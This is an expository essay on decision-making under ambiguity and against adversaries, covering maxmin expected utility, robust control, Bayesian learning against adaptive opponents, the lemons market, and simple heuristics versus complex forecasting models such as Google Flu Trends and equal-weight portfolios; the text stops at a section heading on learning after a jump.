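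The economist Frank Knight had drawn a related distinction in 1921. An agent faces *risk* if it knows the probabilities, from the design of a roulette wheel or from long records, and *uncertainty* if it does not. Economists now call the second case Knightian uncertainty. A possible opponent creates it because the agent doesn't know how likely an attack is and may also be unable to list the forms an attack could take. Most of the formal theory deals with unknown probabilities rather than an incomplete list of possibilities, which is much harder to handle.

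### The worst case in a set of probabilities

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player wins a prize for drawing a given color. Most people prefer the first urn whichever color wins, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both preferences. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think that the chance of drawing red from the second is less than one half. Someone who also prefers the first urn when black wins must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

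Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that such choices can follow a consistent rule. Their agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and values an action f by its worst expected utility in the set:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

The agent then picks the action with the highest V, so the rule is called *maxmin expected utility*. Suppose a bet pays 100 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and a safe alternative pays 40. If we treat these payoffs as utilities, the bet's expected utility is between 30 and 60. A maxmin agent values the bet at 30 and takes the 40. A Bayesian who uses the midpoint probability, 0.45, values the bet at 45 and accepts it.

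The maxmin rule follows from axioms much like the standard ones, with two differences. Standard theory requires that if an agent prefers f to g, mixing both with the same third action never reverses the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has a constant payoff. They also add *uncertainty aversion*, which means that if an agent is indifferent between two actions, it likes a mixture of them at least as much. Suppose an event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet of 100 on the event and a bet of 100 against it are each worth 30 to a maxmin agent. Half of each bet pays 50 whatever happens, so the mixture is worth 50. The agent gains from hedging because the two bets have different worst-case probabilities.

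The theorem doesn't specify which probabilities belong in the set, so the axioms don't help an agent decide whether, for example, 0.3 is a sensible lower limit. Nehring (2016) argues that a result of this type redescribes a class of behavior, and that we can't formally infer the reasons for behavior from the behavior alone.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for a choice. Choosing one action over another is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Neither action in the example meets this standard, because the bet is better at probabilities above 0.4 and worse at those below. Choosing the safe payment is only subjectively rational, meaning that its worst case is at least as good as the bet's. An agent that accepts this distinction can defend taking the 40 without claiming that everyone else should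 do the same.

### A limited adversary near a trusted model

One way to choose the set is to start from a model that the agent partly trusts. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, borrow this approach from control engineering. The agent fears that the data come from a distorted version of its model and imagines playing a zero-sum game against an adversary who chooses the distortion. In one version, the agent picks the action that maximizes

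min over Q of { E_Q[u] + θ·KL(Q‖P) }.

P is the trusted model and Q is the adversary's distorted one. The KL term, also called relative entropy, is the same penalty that holds back the adversarial bandit in Ortega and Legg's model. A large θ makes distortion expensive, so the adversary has to stay close to P. If the agent's model gives the bet a probability of 0.45, the results are:

| θ | Probability the adversary chooses | Value of the bet | Choice |
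|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion allowed | 0.45 | 45.0 | Bet |
| 500 | 0.40 | 42.5 | Bet |
| 200 | 0.33 | 39.0 | Safe 40 |

Data can help set the limit on the adversary. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, propose using detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistician would mistake one model for the other. Kasa likewise limits the adversary so that agents hedge only against models that could plausibly have produced the data they have seen.

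Suppose 45 of 100 earlier bets paid, and the adversary may choose only a chance of winning that would produce a record at least this good 5 per cent of the time or more. This rules out 0.30, which would produce such a record only about once in a thousand times. The adversary can go down to about 0.37, and the agent still takes the safe payment. If 450 of 1,000 earlier bets paid, the lower limit rises to about 0.42 and the agent bets.

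This works well against honest mistakes in a model, but not against a bookmaker who plays fair until the agent lowers its guard.

### Too cautious, and not cautious enough

The most common complaint about maxmin is that it is too pessimistic. An agent that knows only that a bet paying 100 has a probability of winning between 0.01 and 0.99 will prefer a certain payment of 2 to the bet. The *Hurwicz criterion* reduces this pessimism by taking a weighted average of the worst and best cases. In the main example, the agent bets unless it gives the worst case more than two thirds of the weight. But the criterion ignores everything between the extremes and doesn't specify how to choose the weight.

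A better reply is that the pessimism suits some environments and not others. If the bookmaker can choose the probability after the customer bets, and profits when the customer loses, then 0.3 is the right forecast. If the probability depends on the weather, nobody is lowering it. An agent who thinks the bookmaker is hostile with probability w, and otherwise uses the midpoint, values the bet at 30w + 45(1 − w). It should accept as long as w is below one third. But the agent then has to supply w, which may be a probability it can't trust.

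Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, use the same contrast to explain how people choose between Ellsberg's urns. They suggest that people develop rules of thumb for real situations where somebody can manipulate the odds, then misapply them in experiments. Avoiding an urn that a stranger has filled is sensible if the stranger also decides which color wins. They regard avoiding it in the laboratory as a mistake, but in their *Rejoinder* they concede that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

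Maxmin can also make an agent too bold, because it protects only against dangers in the agent's set. A commenter on Habryka's *Paranoia* (2025), a LessWrong essay about competent adversaries, asks what happens if the adversary does something the agent never thought of. Habryka replies that the theory doesn't need a special concept for this, because a clever adversary and a very large number of possible attacks are enough to explain the difficulty. The commenter answers that guarding a long border is different from not knowing where the border is. This seems right, since a guard who knows where the border is can at least spread patrols along it.

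*Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) partly covers unlisted dangers, using an agent that has a list of models and worries that every one of them is slightly wrong. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) separates this worry from doubts about how much weight each model deserves. However, relative entropy is infinite if the distorted model allows an event that the trusted one rules out. If the agent's model treats the safe payment of 40 as certain, no permitted adversary can stop it, however small θ is. The method therefore covers wrong probabilities for events the agent has considered, but not events it has left out.

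### When the opponent is learning too

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and shifts probability towards those that predicted the data best. A hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero however much data arrives. This is a serious weakness against an opponent who adapts.

A learner in the penny game believes that the opponent is tossing a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. The learner guesses whichever side has come up more often, and heads if there is a tie. An opponent who knows this always shows the other side, so the play alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails. After 1,000 rounds, the learner has lost every time, yet it is almost certain that the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and it expects to win about half of the coming rounds. Under every bias it considers,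 the chance of losing all 1,000 rounds was at most about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The learner never uses this fact, because none of its hypotheses makes the opponent's play depend on the learner's guesses.

Now suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.001 that the opponent always shows the side it doesn't guess. After nine losses, it will consider this the more likely explanation. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a general result of this kind in 1993. In their model, players repeat a game, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and choose the best reply to those beliefs. If each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, then the players eventually predict each other well and play close to a Nash equilibrium.

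A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because my hypotheses have to include your strategy, which is itself a reply to your beliefs about mine. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that the condition can be impossible to meet. They took games such as matching pennies and changed each player's payoffs by small random amounts that only that player knew. A rational player will choose at random only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, and the changes make such ties vanishingly unlikely, so each player picks a definite side in every round. If both could predict the other's side, the one about to lose would switch and make the other's prediction wrong. Therefore no pair of learning rules lets two perfectly rational players in these games learn to predict each other, even approximately.

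*Diagonalization* (2025), Habryka's follow-up essay, illustrates the conflict with rock, paper, scissors. If Ann foresees that Bob will play rock, she plays paper. But if Bob foresees that, he plays scissors, so Ann's forecast was wrong. A commenter points out that two agents can often predict each other. The contradiction arises only if one of them acts against the other's prediction. For example, two drivers who both keep left can predict each other because neither gains by surprising the other.

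An agent may lack a grain of truth even without an opponent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is too small to store a complete description of its world, so its list of hypotheses never includes the true one, and some of the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning don't apply. Hedge's regret bound still holds because it doesn't require any of the options to be correct.

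### A market for lemons

An agent that can't model a clever opponent may do better to ignore the opponent's claims and refuse to deal. The economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", or bad used cars, is a simple model in which people stop trading because they fear deception.

Suppose that a good car is worth 10,000 to buyers and 8,000 to its owner, and that a lemon is worth 4,000 to buyers. Buyers can't tell them apart. If a share x of the cars are lemons, an average car is worth

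10,000 − 6,000x

to a buyer. Owners of good cars will sell only if this is at least 8,000, so they leave once more than a third of the cars are lemons. With 30 lemons among 100 cars, buyers will pay up to 8,200 and every car can find a buyer. With 40 lemons, they will pay at most 7,600. The 60 good cars leave the market, and buyers then offer no more than 4,000 for the rest. Ten more lemons have stopped 60 trades that would each have created a gain of 2,000.

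An honest inspector could rescue the market. With a certificate, a good car sells for up to 10,000, so the owner can afford to pay up to 2,000 for an inspection. Habryka worries that the inspector may also be crooked, and so may the agency that certifies inspectors. But the inspector doesn't have to be perfect. If an inspection costs 500 and the inspector passes every good car and half of the 40 lemons, a quarter of the certified cars are lemons. Buyers will pay 8,500 for a certified car, which is just enough to keep the good cars on sale. Buyers do need to know roughly how many lemons the inspector passes, which a competent cheat will try to hide.

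Another commenter suggests warranties. A seller who promises to refund 6,000 if the car turns out to be a lemon can charge 10,000 for a good car, but would keep only 4,000 after selling a lemon. No inspector is needed, as long as the seller will still be around to pay.

Buyers who leave this market know the share of lemons and draw the right conclusion from it, as an ordinary Bayesian would. The model therefore supports walking away from some trades, but it only weakly supports the broader claim that knowing less is wise against competent adversaries.

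### Boyd's loop and three responses to adversaries

John Boyd, a colonel in the US Air Force, studied what decides dogfights between fighter planes. He described a pilot as repeating four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. To orient means to work out what the new observations imply. As Habryka presents the theory, a pilot wins by making moves that are hard to observe and interpret, and by acting before the opponent has decided what to do next, so that the opponent is always responding to a situation that has already changed.

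Speed helps in a dogfight because the opponent needs time to work out what is happening, but it doesn't help against an opponent who has already predicted the move. This is why a very short memory fails in the penny game. An agent that acts early also has fewer observations, so it mistakes noise for change more often. The essay has no data on dogfights, and relies on Wikipedia for Boyd's influence on the design of the F-15 and F-16.

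Habryka argues that people facing competent adversaries tend to blind themselves to information, purge the people they distrust, or become unpredictable. *Diagonalization* explains why these responses might work. To control an agent, an adversary has to gather information about it, predict its behavior from that information, and find inputs that reliably make it do what the adversary wants. Purges make it harder to gather information, unpredictability makes the agent's behavior harder to predict, and blinding leaves fewer inputs to exploit.

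Blinding is common in institutions. American courts, for example, keep much evidence from juries so that lawyers can't mislead them. But blinding may exclude true information as well as false. Habryka recounts how Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, found evidence that the United States faced about 600,000 fighters in Vietnam rather than 250,000. A colleague told him that the agency couldn't use even a lower figure of 500,000 because it wasn't official, and the agency accepted a military estimate of 299,000. Habryka uses the story to show how governments limit the numbers that people can argue from. It seems to be better evidence that such limits can exclude the truth, because the restriction protected whoever controlled the official number.

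Habryka's own example is deciding in early 2020 to ignore nearly everything from the CDC, the American public health agency, in the belief that it was lying about masks. Commenters dispute this account. One traces the early advice at least partly to an old scientific mistake about how viruses travel through the air. If so, the agency was wrong rather than hostile, and there was less reason to ignore its advice once it had corrected the mistake.

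When spies are rare, a purge can accuse more innocent people than spies, even if its test is fairly accurate. In an organization of 1,000 people with 10 spies, a test that catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of everyone else will identify 9 spies and about 50 innocent people. The spy it misses is probably among the best at deceiving such tests. Habryka supports purges in some badly run organizations, but warns against ending up with only the competent schemers. An adversary can also exploit people's fear of adversaries. As one commenter notes, cults teach their members to distrust everyone else, and politicians incite purges that remove their rivals.

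The case for unpredictability is stronger in theory, since tossing a fair coin in matching pennies guarantees winning half the rounds on average. Habryka's example is President Nixon's plan to make North Vietnam believe that he might do anything, including use nuclear weapons. A commenter, Unnamed, objects that this was a threat and had little to do with bad information. In the comments on *Diagonalization*, a reader adds that an adversary who can already predict someone fully may want them to make an erratic move. Hackers and con artists often succeed by getting a computer or a person to depart from normal procedure, so it may be safer to stick to a few well-tested actions. It is still possible to choose by tossing a coin, provided that every action the coin can select is safe.

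Being too suspicious does harm even when it doesn't lead to a purge. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) simulates players who reason to different depths about each other's intentions. Players whose depth of reasoning suits their opponents can deceive others and spot deception. Those who reason too deeply mistake simple behavior for a trick and do worse as a result. The simulation covers one simple game, so it shows how this error can arise but not how common it is among people.

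Unnamed also doubts that there are exactly three strategies. *Diagonalization* defends the list within its model but concedes that many of the most effective strategies don't fit, including networks of trust, independent auditors and randomized experiments. Most of these bring in other people or new evidence, while the model contains only the agent and its adversary. The concession is large because an agent with someone honest to ask has much less reason to blind itself.

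### When free information hurts

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower a Bayesian agent's expected utility. The agent can always ignore the information, so on average it does at least as well, and it does better if some result would change its choice. For example, the bet that pays 100 might have a 0.3 or a 0.6 chance of winning, with each equally likely. Without further information, the agent bets and expects 45. If it can learn the true chance first, it takes the safe 40 when the chance is 0.3 and the bet, then worth 60, when the chance is 0.6, for an average of 50.

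The theorem calculates the benefit of listening using the agent's own probabilities. An agent that knows how often a source lies can discount what it hears, and at worst it will ignore the source, so it seems to have no reason to blind itself. But an agent that wrongly trusts a source expects to gain from listening and may lose instead. An agent facing an adversary it can't model may therefore be right to shut out a source completely, although it has to recognize the danger first.

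The theorem also assumes a single probability distribution, so it can fail for maxmin agents. Suppose an agent can take either a safe 40 or a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet is worth 50, so the agent takes it. Now suppose someone has drawn a ball from an urn in which the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7, and offers to reveal whether the coin and ball match, meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the chance of heads is the same as the chance of red, so it is between 0.3 and 0.7. The bet is then worth only 30 to the agent, which takes the 40 instead. The same happens if they don't match. Since the agent will switch to the 40 either way, it would pay up to 10 to avoid hearing the answer.

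Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this aversion to information as a reason to reject such theories. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that information still has a positive value for these agents, but so does commitment. If the agent could bind itself to the bet in advance, hearing the answer would do no harm. It wants to avoid changing its mind later. This explains the behavior, but an agent that can't bind itself still loses 10 by hearing the answer.

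In games, free information can hurt even a perfect Bayesian, because other players may respond to the fact that the agent has it. In the earlier market with 40 lemons among 100 cars, suppose a lemon is worth 3,000 to its owner. If neither owners nor buyers can tell which cars are lemons, the average car is worth 6,000 to owners and 7,600 to buyers. All the cars can then sell for 7,000, and each owner gains 1,000 on average. An owner who secretly learns the quality of their car can keep it if it is good and sell it for 7,000 if it is a lemon, for an average gain of 1,600, as we would expect from Good's theorem.

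But if every owner finds out and the buyers know it, the good cars leave the market. The lemons then sell for perhaps 3,500, and the average gain falls to 200. The owners would have been better off if none of them had been able to examine their cars. For the same reason, a general who is known to ignore spies gives the enemy little reason to plant false reports. Ignorance protects people in this way only if the other side believes they are ignorant. Buyers who suspect that the owners have examined their cars will cut their offers anyway.

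## Forecasting comparisons between simple rules and complex models

Ignoring some information may help an agent that fears deception, and it can also help forecasters when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting models, in which the complex models' errors were on average 27 per cent larger.

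The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues interpret such results through *ecological rationality*, the view that a decision rule is good or bad only relative to the structure of an environment. They study *heuristics*, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) give the example of guessing which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression uses past data to estimate how much weight to give each cue, such as a school's average writing score. *Tallying* just counts how many cues point to each school. In 20 studies, regression fitted known data better, but tallying predicted new cases better on average. *Take-the-best* goes through the cues from most to least reliable and decides on the first one that distinguishes the options. It predicted better still, although it looked up only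 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two.

According to Gigerenzer's *stable-world principle*, complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, and forecasters should simplify when the future is uncertain. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an extract from one of his books, applies the principle to every algorithm that predicts an uncertain future from the past. Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues classify chess, Go and face recognition as stable, and policing, sport and business as unstable. Chess was too complex to be one of Savage's small worlds, but it counts as stable here because its rules never change.

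Some evidence fits this division. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report a 1998 finding by William Sherden that economists predicted very stable quantities, such as government spending, better than simple rules did. Simple rules better predicted volatile quantities, such as interest rates, and the two did about equally well for economic growth.

### Bias and variance

The usual explanation for the success of heuristics divides a method's average squared error into three parts:

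total error = bias² + variance + noise.

No method can reduce the noise. Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction over all the samples of data it might have received. Variance measures how much its predictions differ from one sample to another.

Suppose July days in a town have an average temperature of 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 4. One visitor estimates the average from four July days chosen at random. This estimate has no bias and a variance of 16/4 = 4. Another visitor always guesses 21, which gives a bias of 1 and no variance. The first visitor's mean squared error in estimating the average is therefore 4, and the second's is 1. The first visitor would need more than 16 readings to do better than the second.

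Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 days and used them to predict the temperatures on the other days. More flexible curves fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) gave the best predictions. The curves that were more flexible than this also followed accidental ups and downs in the sample, which is called *overfitting*.

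Nothing changes over time in either example, and the simple method wins because data are scarce. These results therefore support a principle about sample size, not stability. The same is true of the 20 studies of tallying, in which researchers fitted each method to part of a data set and tested it on the rest. A change in the environment causes a different problem, which collecting more data from before the change doesn't solve.

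### Google Flu Trends and the recency heuristic

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits related to flu. The CDC publishes this share every Friday, but only for the previous week. Google's engineers analysed 50 million search terms and chose a model that used 45 of them. They trained it on data from 2003 to 2007. When they tested it on data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

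Swine flu appeared in March 2009 and peaked in October. Google Flu Trends, which had been trained on years with a lot of flu in winter and little in summer, missed the outbreak. Google responded by increasing the model's search terms to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the revised model overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. Google revised it again in 2013 and 2014 and shut it down in 2015.

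Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Flu Trends with what they call the *recency heuristic*: predict that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. They used every week for which Google's estimates exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015, and in each week they took the estimate from the version then in use. They also tested a linear regression that predicts this week's share from last week's, and two cruder rules. The average share was about 1.8 per cent. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points:

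| Method | Final CDC figures | First-release CDC figures |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 1.8 | 1.94 |
| Same as a year ago | 0.73 | – |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Regression on last week's share | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Recency heuristic | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The heuristic was also more accurate than Flu Trends in most weeks in all ten regions of the country. Google's first revision doesn't seem to have helped, because the average error was still 0.38 afterward.

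Katsikopoulos and colleagues give several reasons for the result. Flu Trends relied on a seasonal pattern that swine flu didn't follow. Its first two versions became less accurate the longer they were in use. Many people also searched for flu because they had read about it in the news, not because they were ill, which changed the relationship between searches and illness. These problems arose without an adversary, since nobody was searching to mislead Google.

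The heuristic amounts to a learning rate of 1, which suits a series with high volatility and little noise. Flu fits this description well, because its level changes over the season and the CDC's figure summarises a very large number of visits.

The last column of the table uses the CDC's first-release figures, which the CDC later revises but which are all a forecaster would have had at the time. With these figures, the regression had a smaller mean error than the heuristic, though the heuristic still did better on a measure based on the median. All the errors are larger in this column, partly because it leaves out some summer weeks with little flu. Flu Trends performs worst of the three serious methods with either set of figures. But it used search data, while the regression and the heuristic shared a different source, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

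### Simplicity or adaptability

The journal that published the comparison also published four commentaries. Three share the title *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. They are by the economist Castle (2021), by Ben Taieb and Taylor, and by Moss, who models infectious diseases.

Castle argues that the heuristic succeeded because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. Always predicting the long-run average is just as simple, but it doesn't adapt at all. Suppose the average share of flu-related visits jumps from 2 to 5 per cent and stays there. Forecasts from a model with the old average built in will be about 3 points too low every week until someone corrects the model. The recency heuristic makes this error once, then predicts from the new level the following week. Complex models can also adapt this way, and Castle cites a method for making them do so.

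Adapting so fast adds error when the average hasn't changed. A model that forecasts the true average misses only by this week's noise. The recency heuristic misses by this week's noise and last week's combined, which doubles the variance of its error. Katsikopoulos and colleagues say that the heuristic has zero variance because it has no parameters to estimate. This is true in the sense that training data can't distort the rule, but each forecast still contains the noise of the latest observation.

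The heuristic also fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every week, it always predicts half the correct number. Castle adds that seasonal patterns matter for flu. Research by Jurgen Doornik suggests that an unusually high level at Thanksgiving, when there is normally little flu, is a sign of a bad winter. It also suggests that searches for terms such as "cough" do help to predict visits. Copying the figure from a year ago is a crude way to use the season, so the error of 0.73 in the table is weak evidence about better seasonal models.

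Ben Taieb and Taylor object that one data series and a few rival methods can't support a general conclusion. Using ten regions only partly addresses this objection, since the same epidemics affect all of them. In flu forecasting competitions, combinations of models have consistently beaten simple benchmarks. Ben Taieb and Taylor also doubt that the bias–variance account covers modern machine learning. A neural network can have enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, sometimes better than a smaller network. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how badly a model will overfit.

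Moss accepts the recency heuristic as a baseline but points out that one week's notice is too short to prepare for an outbreak. A government deciding whether to require face masks also needs a forecast for each choice, because its decision will change the course of the epidemic, but the heuristic gives the same forecast for both.

In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues test rules that take trends into account. These rules add a fraction a of the latest change to the latest figure:

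forecast = last week + a × (last week − the week before).

With a = 0 this is the recency heuristic. With a = 1 it is a new rule, the *trend-recency heuristic*, which predicts that the latest change will repeat. They also tested a = 0.44, the value that worked best on data from 2004 to 2007. If the share rose from 2 to 3 per cent last week, the three forecasts for this week are 3, 4 and 3.44 per cent. Using the trend reduced the mean absolute error only slightly. When they measured errors as percentages of the actual share, the recency heuristic did better than the trend-recency heuristic and came within one percentage point of the version with a = 0.44.

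In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues also dispute Castle's view that forecasters can control overfitting by keeping only variables that pass a very strict significance test. With 10,000 irrelevant variables and a threshold of 0.0001, only about one would pass by chance. They answer that Google had cut 50 million search terms to 45 and still failed. Both points can be right, because a strict test removes chance correlations but not a genuine relationship that later changes.

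The reply doesn't test model combinations, epidemiological models or adaptive machine-learning methods, so the objection about weak competing models still applies. Katsikopoulos and colleagues do agree that neither simple nor complex models are better in general, and that the task is to find out which models suit which situations.

### Equal weights in investment

In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best balance of risk and return. To use his method, an investor needs to know each asset's expected return and variance, and how the assets' returns vary together. The simplest alternative, known as 1/N, is to divide the money equally among the N assets.

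DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal weights with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. One of their measures was the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its standard deviation. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weights.

An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how optimising can go wrong. Two assets each have a true expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return as 9 per cent, the formula recommends putting 635 per cent of the money into it and betting 535 per cent against the other. Because the assets are almost identical, the formula treats a small difference between their returns as a nearly riskless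 profit. The equal split avoids this error because it ignores the estimates.

DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how much data the basic optimising model needs before it is expected to outperform equal weights. It needs about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50, whereas investors typically use 60 or 120 months. The calculation assumes a stationary market, so it again shows the effect of scarce data without any change in the environment. DeMiguel and colleagues use equal weights as a benchmark and do not recommend them as a strategy.

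Later work qualifies this result in several ways. *Bounds on Portfolio Quality* (2014) examines American shares from 1927 to 2013, divided into ten industries plus the market as a whole. The portfolio that was best in hindsight had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.99, compared with 0.65 for equal weights. But if 0.99 is the best ratio possible, an investor who estimates the weights from five years of data can expect at most 0.57. Equal weights were therefore likely to beat weights estimated from five years of data, but could lose to weights estimated from a much longer record.

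*An updated review of (sub-)optimal diversification models* (2018) tested 16 strategies on six data sets. Most of the newer strategies did better than equal weights, but generally not consistently or by a statistically significant margin. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) extended the data to 2023. More strategies beat equal weights than in the original study, but none did so on every data set.

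Two of Gelmini and Uberti's data sets cover the same period, 1982 to 2023. For the ten industries plus the market, the basic optimising model had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal weights. For 24 portfolios based mostly on companies' size and book value, the model had a ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal weights. Knowing whether the period was "stable" or "unstable" could not have predicted both results. The ranking also depends on the measure, because the model did worse than equal weights on both data sets when Gelmini and Uberti subtracted a fixed penalty for risk from the average return.

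### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth suggested comparing the situation where people learn with the one where they later apply what they have learned. A learning environment is *kind* if past experience is representative of the later situation and feedback is prompt and accurate, and *wicked* if experience is misleading. For example, a manager who sees how well new employees perform, but never how the rejected applicants would have done, can't find out whether the selection method works. Hogarth's best-known example is a doctor famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and probably spread the disease with his hands, but every correct prediction made him more confident in his method.

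In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skill of people such as firefighters, published a paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that it should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues that reliably predict what will happen, and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. They warned that an expert's confidence is not good evidence that either condition holds.

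Before relying on a forecast, an agent can check how soon it will learn whether a prediction was right, whether it sees the results of the options it rejects, whether its own actions affect the outcome, and whether the cues have worked so far. But as with tests for randomness, good past results can't rule out a later change.

At the beginning of 2009, Google Flu Trends seemed to meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The CDC provided a clear result every week, and the search terms had predicted it very well. But the hundreds of weeks in the training data covered only a handful of winters, and virologists knew that new strains of flu can spread out of season. To foresee that the model might fail, Google needed to know what causes epidemics as well as how accurate the model had been.

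Indifferent and adversarial environments can each be kind or wicked. A chess player faces an opponent who is trying to win, but the rules are fixed and the results are clear, so the player can learn well from experience. Someone running a fraudulent investment scheme may pay the first investors promptly and in full. Until the money disappears, the investors' experience meets every test for a kind environment.

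### Predicting which method will win

A useful theory of ecological rationality should predict which method will win before anyone compares the results. Researchers have come closest to this when the main difficulty is too little data. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite work from 1975 which found that tallying did well when the cues were correlated, when even the best weights explained at most half of the variation, and when there were no more than ten cases per cue. A forecaster can estimate all three conditions in advance, but none of them concerns change in the environment.

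For take-the-best, theorists have identified environments in which ignoring the less important cues introduces no bias. In one type, each cue outweighs all the less important ones combined, so they can never reverse the prediction based on it. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment of this type and compared take-the-best with a more complex version that takes account of how the cues are related. The more complex version predicted better there, but take-the-best did better in a second artificial environment. In both cases the difference came almost entirely from variance, so one could not tell from a theorem about bias which version would predict better.

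Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, propose a test for whether to weight several forecasts equally. It uses a square table of the variances and covariances of the forecasts' errors. Equal weights give the combined forecast the smallest error variance exactly when every row of this table has the same sum. For example, if two forecasts have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, equal weights are best. If the variances are 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a combined variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for equal weights.

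The true table is unknown, so Feng and colleagues use two successive periods of past data. They estimate the best weights from the first period and use the second to calculate how far to move those weights towards equality. They applied the method to forecasts of American share returns from 1996 to 2019, using 13 predictors. For forecasts one month ahead, it often produced almost equal weights, and it could beat the historical average return even when equal weights and fully optimised weights did not. For forecasts one or two years ahead, it moved the weights less towards equality, and versions of the optimised weights did better than the new method. With data up to December 2024, it still did well one month ahead, but its gains were smaller overall.

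The method forecasts which weights will work, because it sets them before the test period begins. It chooses the weights that would have worked best in the second period and assumes that the next period will be similar. It therefore relies on past performance, as Hedge does, and doesn't identify the type of environment independently. An abrupt change after the second period would make its forecast unreliable.

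Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, support research on heuristics but conclude that how people match heuristics to environments is far from settled. People can learn which heuristic suits an environment only if the environment stays the same for long enough.

To test the stable-world principle directly, researchers would have to classify many series as stable or unstable, predict which method should win on each, and only then compare the forecasts. None of these studies did this. Sherden's division between stable and volatile quantities resembles such a test, but he based it on the results of past forecasts. Without a classification made in advance, a defender of the principle can call any environment unstable after a complex model fails in it.

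## Experiments on how people tell noise from change

In a laboratory, experimenters can set how much of the variation in a quantity is noise and how much is change, which records of flu or share prices don't show. They can then compare people with an ideal learner. If the true value drifts, as the Kalman filter assumes, the ideal learning rate rises with volatility and falls with noise. Most experiments find that people respond correctly to volatility, but their findings about noise conflict.

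### Faster learning in volatile blocks

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. The screen showed how much each colour would pay, but participants had to learn from past outcomes how likely each was to be correct. *Simultaneous representation of a spectrum of dynamically changing value estimates*, which analyses brain scans of 17 people doing a task of this kind, explains that each session had two parts. The probabilities stayed the same in one part and kept changing in the other, and nobody told participants when the switch happened.

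Participants learned faster when the probabilities kept changing, much as an ideal learner would. Behrens and colleagues compared a Bayesian model that estimates volatility with a standard model that has one fitted learning rate per person. The Bayesian model predicted 87 per cent of choices and the standard one 85 per cent. This small difference added up over many choices, so the full record was about 10³⁶ times as probable under the Bayesian model, even though that model had fewer fitted parameters.

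People can learn about two things at different speeds at the same time. In *Affective bias as a rational response* (2017), Erdem Pulcu and Michael Browning had participants track wins and losses separately. Participants used a higher learning rate for whichever was more volatile.

These experiments do not show whether people can tell volatility from noise. Piray and Daw (2021) point out in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* that studies like that of Behrens and colleagues did not vary noise, and could not easily have done so. When each outcome is either a reward or no reward, its variance depends only on the probability of reward, so changing the noise also changes the value people are trying to learn.

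### Learning after a jump

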